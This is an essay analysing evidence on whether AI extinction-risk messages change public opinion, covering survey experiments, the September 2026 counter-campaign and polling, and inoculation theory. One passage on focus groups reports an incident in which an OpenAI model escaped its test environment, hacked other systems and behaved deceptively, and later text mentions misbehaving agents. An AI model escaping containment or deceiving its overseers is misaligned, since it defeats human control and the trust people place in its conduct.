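Without a control group, it is hard to tell why the newcomers' answers changed. They may have found the argument convincing, or they may have felt pressure to give the expected answer after an hour on the subject. The surveys were anonymous, which would reduce that pressure but not remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. Soares was also assessing his own talk about his own book.

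The audience was also unusual, because people chose to attend an event with an alarming title and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%. AI researchers gave 5% in 2023 to a similar question, though theirs did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The event is better evidence about people who are already interested than about the public.

Experts' views also changed little in a randomised test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a *WIRED* article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted in much the same way to very different texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the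 study could have missed a moderate effect.

Field also found that experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always switch off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who already take the danger seriously have more reason to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the readings might also have had more effect, though they were short.

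### Articles and videos

Some of the earliest tests came from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. In December 2022 it showed news articles or videos about AI risk to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

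In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. A Fox News article and another *Time* article raised it least, by about four. The group concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80% of participants had some trust in *Time*, CNN, CNBC and *The Economist*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length and content, and only 50 people saw each one. Participants came from Prolific, a survey platform whose users lean liberal, so Fox News might do better with a more typical audience.

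Neither test had a control group. The group's measure of "awareness" is especially prone to overstating the effect, because it counted people who ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction without subtracting those who ranked it lower. People who have just watched a video about AI are also likely to think of AI when asked to name a threat.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported that 79% of 100 people said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading for about three minutes. But Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand and relied on them to judge how the text had affected them. Twenty of the 100 were friends and family.

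Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, although they were mainly studying whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks", changes what people believe about it. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms.

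After reading the packet of articles, people viewed AI's effect on society less favourably. The evidence for this change is very strong, because the results were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they had not. Readers also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the change. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to AI x-risk, that humans might lose control of AI.

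In the main experiment, with another 718 people, describing a chatbot in human terms made little or no difference. Readers seem to respond more to what an article claims than to whether it says a chatbot thinks.

In experiments, extinction warnings can change people's views on AI, but so can messages that favor it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Many people probably hold their views on AI weakly enough that a short message can move them in either direction.

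### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the "distraction hypothesis", the complaint of AI ethics researchers that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. These are the largest experiments on AI x-risk messages described here.

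Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31. That rise is proportionally about half as large, and it could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

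If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. In the first experiment they raised it slightly, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

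These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that fearing extinction more means worrying about discrimination less. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space, and parliamentary committees and research funders have limited time and money to divide between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes drew a similarly limited conclusion, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

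Another version of the hypothesis holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and that the resulting investment and hype draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and hype doesn't necessarily stop people from dealing with present harms. Survey experiments can't settle the question, which would require records of news coverage, grants and parliamentary hearings from before and after the warnings became prominent.

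### Should campaigners mention extinction at all?

A message can change what people believe without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talking directly about extinction will not build a public movement. They take the danger seriously and want stricter rules on AI, so their disagreement with other campaigners is about tactics.

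Part of their case comes from psychology. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth. Few would guess that something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover is outside everyone's experience.

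On Trippenbach and colleagues' account, a precedent matters more than the size of the danger. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is famous for its effect on public opinion, even though nobody has lived through a full nuclear war. They point out that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would most and least move them to act, such as by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six themes.

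This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but a message can rank last and still persuade people. If one message raised everyone's concern by five points and the others raised it by ten, the first would lose every comparison. The theory about reminders of death also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people who read about extinction became slightly more convinced of the danger. Defensiveness might still appear later, though, or affect what people are willing to do.

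Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some support to the idea that precedent matters. In these focus groups, participants registered their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, warnings from technology executives failed to convince conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks more plausible.

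Participants also began mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. The incident seems to have given them a reason to take seriously a story they already knew. But the August script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood, which may have helped. A consultancy ran the groups, which were small, and there was no control group. If the incident did make the difference, the October 2025 ranking may understate how well extinction messages would do now.

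### Why effects shrink outside surveys

In all these experiments, researchers showed people a message and asked for their opinions soon afterwards. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this approach can make. Its subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on basic income, and it did so for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and at the end some of these users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

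The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Eight weeks of subtle persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 51st. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The subtle persuasion shifted it by one point, which could be chance.

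One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage it, but 40% of users in the subtle group still never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments that did reach people were passing remarks in a few conversations about other subjects, and the weekly surveys gave no clear sign that their effect built up over time.

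Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for this study, although the result makes one feared misuse of AI look less dangerous.

Warnings about AI have the same problem reaching people. If an article raises readers' estimates of extinction risk by 6.8 points, the average in the Observatory's first test, but only 5% of adults read it (an invented figure) and half of the effect lasts, the average for all adults rises by 0.17 points (6.8 × 0.05 × 0.5). A poll with a four-point margin of error could not detect that. The people who choose to read the article will also tend to be already interested, and outside a survey they can stop after the first paragraph or read a rebuttal the next day.

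The tenfold gap in the chatbot study can't be applied directly to AI x-risk. Campaigners make their case openly and can repeat it, and a frightening article may start conversations among friends that surveys don't record. If people need several others to reinforce the idea before they believe in AI x-risk, an experiment that isolates each reader could even underestimate a message's influence in a close-knit group. It would still exaggerate the message's influence on people who never see it.

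Earlier messages may also have already persuaded some of the people who were easiest to persuade. Before showing people anything, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to name three possible causes of extinction. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives a much higher figure after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, as at Harvard, the same article should have less effect on average as more people hear the argument.

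### What lasts, and what people do

There is little direct evidence on how long the effects of AI x-risk messages last, because these studies measured opinions only during or just after the session. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original.

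A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect lasts. If the effect kept fading by 40% every three weeks, about 13% of it would remain after 12 weeks (0.6⁴), but it might also stop fading. Americans' concern about extinction fell after 2023, as we would expect if warnings wear off without repetition, though other things may have caused the fall.

Even less is known about behaviour. One of Hoes and Gilardi's measures was signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their conclusions on how participants rated the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act and did not observe whether anyone acted. People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they will do, since few of the New York University students who expressed interest in a newsletter clicked on the link to it.

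A convincing test would assign messages at random, question people again after several months, and record whether they had donated, written to a politician or joined a group. It would also need to be very large, because a few people can react strongly even when the average effect is small. The *Time* article that raised estimates by 11 points in the Observatory's test also turned John Sherman, the Baltimore video producer, into a full-time campaigner. If one reader in 10,000 reacts as he did, a test with 50 readers has about a 0.5% chance of including one.

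## What have counter-movements done, and did they slow the spread?

In most of the experiments on AI risk messages, people read a warning with no rebuttal. In ordinary life, someone who hears that AI could end humanity may soon hear that the claim is a hoax or a marketing trick. Some of the people who say this belong to organised efforts against the AI safety movement, and the president of the United States joined them in September 2026.

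The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in 1996 that a counter-movement is likely to form when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. They also argued that opposing movements tend to sustain each other, because each gives the other a threat to recruit against. A side that loses in one place, such as Congress, often moves the fight to another, such as the states.

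The AI safety movement met the first two conditions in 2023, when its open letters made headlines and calls for a pause threatened companies and their investors. Its opponents gained their most powerful ally in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. On this theory, a surge of attacks on a movement can be a sign that its ideas are gaining influence.

### Opponents with different aims

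The theory fits AI ethics scholars least well, because they were studying discrimination and the treatment of workers before the letters appeared. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing. But they also wanted regulation, and their demands could all be met without reducing anyone's fear of extinction. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, worry about extinction and worry about present harms did not compete.

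Effective accelerationists oppose a pause and want AI to be developed faster. Their movement, often shortened to e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". Accelerationists think that markets and technology improve human life and that slowing them down is the real danger. Marc Andreessen brought a similar view to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. His list of enemy ideas included both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", although proponents of the two had spent much of that year criticising each other.

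Andreessen's argument would be familiar to an effective altruist because it weighs the lives lost to delay against the lives delay might save. Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2003 and concluded that delay does great harm, but that even a small reduction in extinction risk matters more. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely AI is to cause extinction, since someone who puts the chance at zero has a good reason to speed up AI development.

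*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks attributes alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. According to Scribner, Sacks also thinks the regulations these groups want could handicap the United States against its competitors. The funding is real, but it probably didn't create the fear, which polls show was already common in 2015.

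Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction did badly, while messages about AI in warfare and the environment did better. Messages about jobs and children also moved people to act. Ng expects campaigners to switch to these subjects and present them one-sidedly. He compares this to the oil industry's efforts to make people afraid of nuclear power, and blames those efforts for millions of deaths from air pollution.

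Testing messages is normal in politics, and a popular argument can also be a sound one. Ng's complaint is stronger against a campaigner who cares only about extinction but talks only about children than against one who worries about both. The first case would resemble the bait-and-switch that critics accuse effective altruism of, with child safety in place of malaria nets. Ng has an interest in the outcome, since his business depends on enthusiasm for AI.

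Ng writes that "doomsayers" were pushing the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "our community beat it back". Concern about extinction did fall in YouGov's polls after 2023, but that may have been because the effect of the open letters wore off, and by spring 2026 concern was almost back to its earlier level.

Ng may have a better case on legislation. In 2024 he and Andreessen's investment firm were among the opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The governor vetoed it. Ng also writes in his letter that campaigners who failed to win support in Washington turned to the states, the kind of move that Meyer and Staggenborg predicted. He supports a White House plan to stop states from passing laws that limit AI development.

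### Money and elections

The industry's political committees try to influence who makes the laws. Leading the Future, the network that Andreessen's firm backs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. That is at least five times what Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a group on the safety side.

Elections are a poor test of whether such spending changes what people believe about AI. Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, whose 2024 advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. A committee can defeat a candidate by attacking their record on another issue, and voters may remain as afraid of AI as before. The defeat could still slow regulation, because other politicians may decide AI is too risky to take up.

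The industry did badly in November 2026 where people could vote directly on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the votes don't show what people thought about extinction risk. They do suggest that the industry's money had not made AI popular.

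### The September campaign

The attacks of September 2026 followed a week of unusually prominent warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

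Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that week that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" and linked it to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. In Ireland on 13 September, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

The next day Trump wrote in a series of Truth Social posts that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax, and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, during a live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Stan reports that Vice President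 JD Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

Trump's posts also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is reasonable, but his allies' answers conflict. Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will restrict the free models that compete with theirs. If he is right, regulation would make those companies richer, whereas Trump thinks it would ruin them. The simplest answer is that some executives believe their own warnings. In a *Politico* poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans agreed, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

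Other officials criticized effective altruism itself. The Department of War posted its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

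The longest statement of the case came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. The Free Press published his essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), on the day of Trump's posts. In it, he called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He argued that a philosophy that counts everyone equally has no reason to put America, or even humanity, first, and he mentioned EA's concern for shrimp. He compared EA's "doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply.

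Sankar's claim about the discourse is well supported, since the movement supplied many of the terms used in it and paid for much of the early research. The idea of a vanguard fits less well. In Lenin's sense, a vanguard leads people who do not yet see what is good for them, but by September 2026 most Americans already wanted AI to slow down, and few of them could have said what effective altruism was.

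The pro-AI message seems to have suited Trump before anyone built a campaign around it. Basu points out that the case for AI offers him a race with China that America is winning, huge construction projects, a rising stock market and a class of experts telling him no. Ideological fit can therefore help a counter-movement's ideas spread as much as it helps the movement's.

Trump soon moved away from his position that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. He met AI company leaders at the end of September, and in November, two months after stating that position, he discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said both should keep AI "always under human control". Trump had not conceded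 that AI might destroy humanity, and nothing he described would bind a company.

### What the polls show

Nine days after Trump's posts, Forlini wrote that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the campaign began. She cited the *Politico* poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Public First conducted that poll from 13 to 15 September. Some respondents answered before the posts appeared, and most of the rest had had little time to hear about them, so the 63% is closer to a baseline than a measure of the campaign's effect.

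The table compares that poll with others from before and after 14 September. The party columns show results for Democrats and Republicans, except for *Politico*'s poll, which groups people by their 2024 vote.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | View | All adults | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 68% | 56% |
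| *Politico* | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | – | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The gap between the parties was 10 points in *Politico*'s poll and 24 and 22 points in the two polls that followed within two weeks, but differences in the questions could explain most of the increase. *Politico* counted people who saw even a moderate risk, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) counted only those who called the risks very serious. Strong answers often divide the parties more than mild ones. However, Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give the most extreme answer in *Politico*'s poll, that they were "almost certain" AI could wipe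 out humanity.

The July and late September polls used nearly the same question, so they make a fairer comparison. The later poll is from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a report by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Between the two polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast rose by one point overall, with a rise of eight points among Democrats and a fall of two among Republicans.

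Even these changes may not be real. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and YouGov does not, and the polls used slightly different wording ("developing too fast" and "advancing too quickly"). The changes could also be due to sampling error. If a third of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents were Democrats, the margin of error for them alone would be about five points (2.9 × √3). If YouGov's margin for Democrats was at least as large, a change would have to exceed about seven points (√(5² + 5²)) before chance became an unlikely explanation. The rise among Democrats is barely larger than that, and the fall among Republicans is much smaller.

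The Quinnipiac University Poll asked exactly the same question in March and again for a poll published on 30 September: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In the second poll, 53% said more harm, little changed from the first. This is the cleanest comparison of the period, but the question is about everyday life rather than existential risk, and other news in the six months between the polls could have affected the answers.

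Wording also explains why the autumn's polls seem to conflict on stopping AI. *Politico* offered two choices, and 48% wanted to pause development while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. People who want a slowdown apparently choose a pause when a poll offers nothing milder.

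The president does not seem to have persuaded the public as a whole. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Nearly a month later, International Business Times reported much the same figure in *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026). In a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought people would have little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

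Trump's own voters had not all followed him either. While he was calling the danger a hoax, 44% of them told *Politico*'s pollster that they would pause AI, and 40% said they would continue.

### Why the polls can't settle it

The campaign began because worry was already in the news, so a comparison of opinion before and after it starts at an unusual moment. If the executives' warnings had raised the share of worried people by six points and Trump's campaign had lowered it by five, polls would show a rise of one point. They would show the same rise if the warnings had added one point and the campaign had done nothing.

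Reports about OpenAI's misbehaving agents also kept appearing through September and October, and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. The campaign may have made some people more worried, either because they first heard the warnings from someone denying them or because they distrust whatever Trump says.

Republican opinion is a possible sign that the campaign worked, but only on the assumption that the two parties would otherwise have moved together. If the warnings pushed Democrats up by eight points and would have done the same to Republicans, Trump's intervention held Republicans about ten points below where they would have been. But the parties had not moved together for three years. By mid-September, YouGov had already reported that concern about AI ending humanity had risen among liberals since 2023 and stayed flat among conservatives, so the gap could have widened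 that month without Trump's intervention.

Trust in AI was already falling among the administration's own supporters before the campaign. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust had dropped from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group, though they were still the most trusting. Trump may have slowed that decline or had no effect on it.

Britain provides a rough comparison, because the administration was not trying to persuade British voters. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its poll to the same week of warnings. Worry rose in both Britain and the United States, which suggests that the warnings, or the events behind them, mattered more than the American argument about effective altruism. For a stronger comparison, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in both countries before and after 14 September. An even better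 test would be an experiment in which researchers showed Trump's posts to a random half of a sample and compared their answers with those of the other half, separately for each party.

### Publicity or partisanship?

Attacks on an obscure movement make more people aware of it. The last careful survey of EA's name recognition, done by Rethink Priorities in early 2025, found that only 1% to 2% of US adults really knew of it. Without a newer survey, nobody can say how many people first heard of EA through the campaign.

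More fame could bring EA more supporters even if it ruined the movement's reputation. In 2025 about two-thirds of the people who knew of EA viewed it favourably, and these sympathisers made up roughly 0.7% of adults. If a tenth of adults knew of EA and only a fifth of those liked it (both figures are invented), sympathisers would make up 2% of adults, about three times as many. That could be a net gain for a movement that needs a small number of committed recruits, but it would hurt anyone trying to pass a law, because the number of people who disliked EA would have grown much faster.

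The greater danger for the AI safety movement is that fear of AI becomes a matter of party loyalty. Voters without a firm view on a subject often take one from politicians they trust. Trump compared the AI warnings to those about climate change. Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar opinions on climate change in the late 1990s, then drifted far apart. If the same happened with AI, worry could rise more among Democrats than it fell among Republicans. The national average would go up, but a bill that needed votes from both parties would become harder to pass. Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks on EA will undo the agreement that had begun to form on AI rules.

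That common ground remained at the end of September. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The parties differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

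Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on the issue, either. In AP-NORC's poll 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Voters can't easily take their opinion of AI from a party they don't trust on the subject, and since November Republicans have had two messages from Trump to choose between, one that the danger is a hoax and the other that AI needs guardrails.

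## Can a public be inoculated against these ideas?

According to inoculation theory, people resist a persuasive message better if someone has already warned them about it and explained what is wrong with it. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax after warnings about AI had already filled the news, so by this theory he would have done better to speak before they did.

### How inoculation works

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. Boston Review traces his interest to a scare about American soldiers whose captors had supposedly "brainwashed" them. McGuire compared such persuasion to a viral infection. He thought people were most vulnerable when they had never had to defend a belief, so he tested the theory on truisms that hardly anyone questions, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal.

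An inoculation warns people that someone will try to change their minds, then presents a weakened form of the argument and refutes it. The warning should make them want to defend their belief, and the refutation gives them material to defend it with. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate change experiment in which researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public, and gave them facts that answered the false claims. This partly protected them when they later read the misinformation in full.

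An inoculation against AI x-risk might warn readers that campaigners will soon tell them AI is going to escape human control. It might then mention the argument that a powerful system would stop people from switching it off, and reply that engineers would notice such behaviour in testing and correct it. (Experts disagree about whether that reply is right.)

In 2010 the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of several decades of experiments. Inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who had received no message, by about 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* notes that inoculated people also did better than people who had only read arguments for what they already believed. Inoculation worked equally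 well whether or not it had mentioned the arguments people later faced, which is useful because campaigners can find new ones. A stronger sense of threat did not significantly increase resistance, although McGuire's theory gives threat an important role.

The protection fades. Banas and Rains found that it held up over moderate delays but weakened after two weeks. There is less evidence about longer periods, since 35 of the 42 studies in a later review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, measured the effect immediately. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), a trial with 4,293 US voters, found that messages written with AI help reduced belief in election rumours for at least a week. People encounter the idea of AI x-risk repeatedly over many years, so they would probably need repeated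 inoculation against it.

### Refuting a claim or exposing a trick

McGuire's inoculations refuted particular arguments. Many newer ones instead teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices, on any subject. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) calls these two approaches issue-specific and technique-based. The technique-based approach is attractive because nobody has to predict the next false claim.

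The best-known field test of this approach took place on YouTube in 2022, when Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, some of them from Google, ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements. Within a day, they asked some users one question. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique in a made-up headline about five percentage points more often than those who had not. The gain was small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. However, recognising a technique is easier than resisting a real message from someone you trust.

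Inoculation can work against political movements too. The communication researcher Kurt Braddock gave people a warning and a refutation before they read propaganda from a left-wing or right-wing extremist group. These readers found the group less credible than other readers did and were less inclined to support it. But few readers would have considered supporting an extremist group anyway, whereas worrying about AI is common.

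Specific refutation may work better than general advice to be sceptical. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined results from 27,996 people and found that the interventions had a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking details such as dates and numbers tended to work better than promoting general scepticism. Some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking.

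Refuting a claim after people have come to believe it is called debunking. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. The false information still influenced people after the correction, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. These figures can't show whether inoculation works better than debunking, because the two kinds of study asked people to believe different things and measured belief in different ways.

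Researchers also disagree about whether debunking works on scientific subjects. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their finding that attempts to correct false beliefs about science do not succeed on average. Their critics argue that such corrections work.

### Better judgement or more distrust?

Inoculation might make people reject more false claims simply by making them distrust everything. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate this distrust from better judgement. The theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator can catch more enemy planes by getting better at telling planes from static, or by reporting more blips as planes. The second method also produces more false alarms.

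The measure of how well people tell true from false is called d′ ("d-prime"). Researchers convert the share of true items that people believe, and the share of false items, into positions on a bell curve (z), then subtract one from the other:

d′ = z(true items believed) − z(false items believed)

Suppose people believe 70% of true news items and 40% of false ones. Then d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. After a training course, they believe 60% of the true items and 30% of the false ones, so d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), still about 0.78. The course has not improved people's ability to tell true items from false ones, though a researcher who looked only at the false items would call it a success.

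| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After a course that only adds distrust | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

Making people more distrustful does more harm when most of what they read is true. If 90 of every 100 items are true, the first course leads people to reject nine more true items and only one more false one.

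Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how this criticism gained support. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with games that teach players about manipulation. Players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false. Emma Hoes, who also worked on the experiments with extinction headlines, found the same pattern with colleagues in 2024, using data they had collected independently.

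The defenders replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling true items from false ones without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing, but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it.

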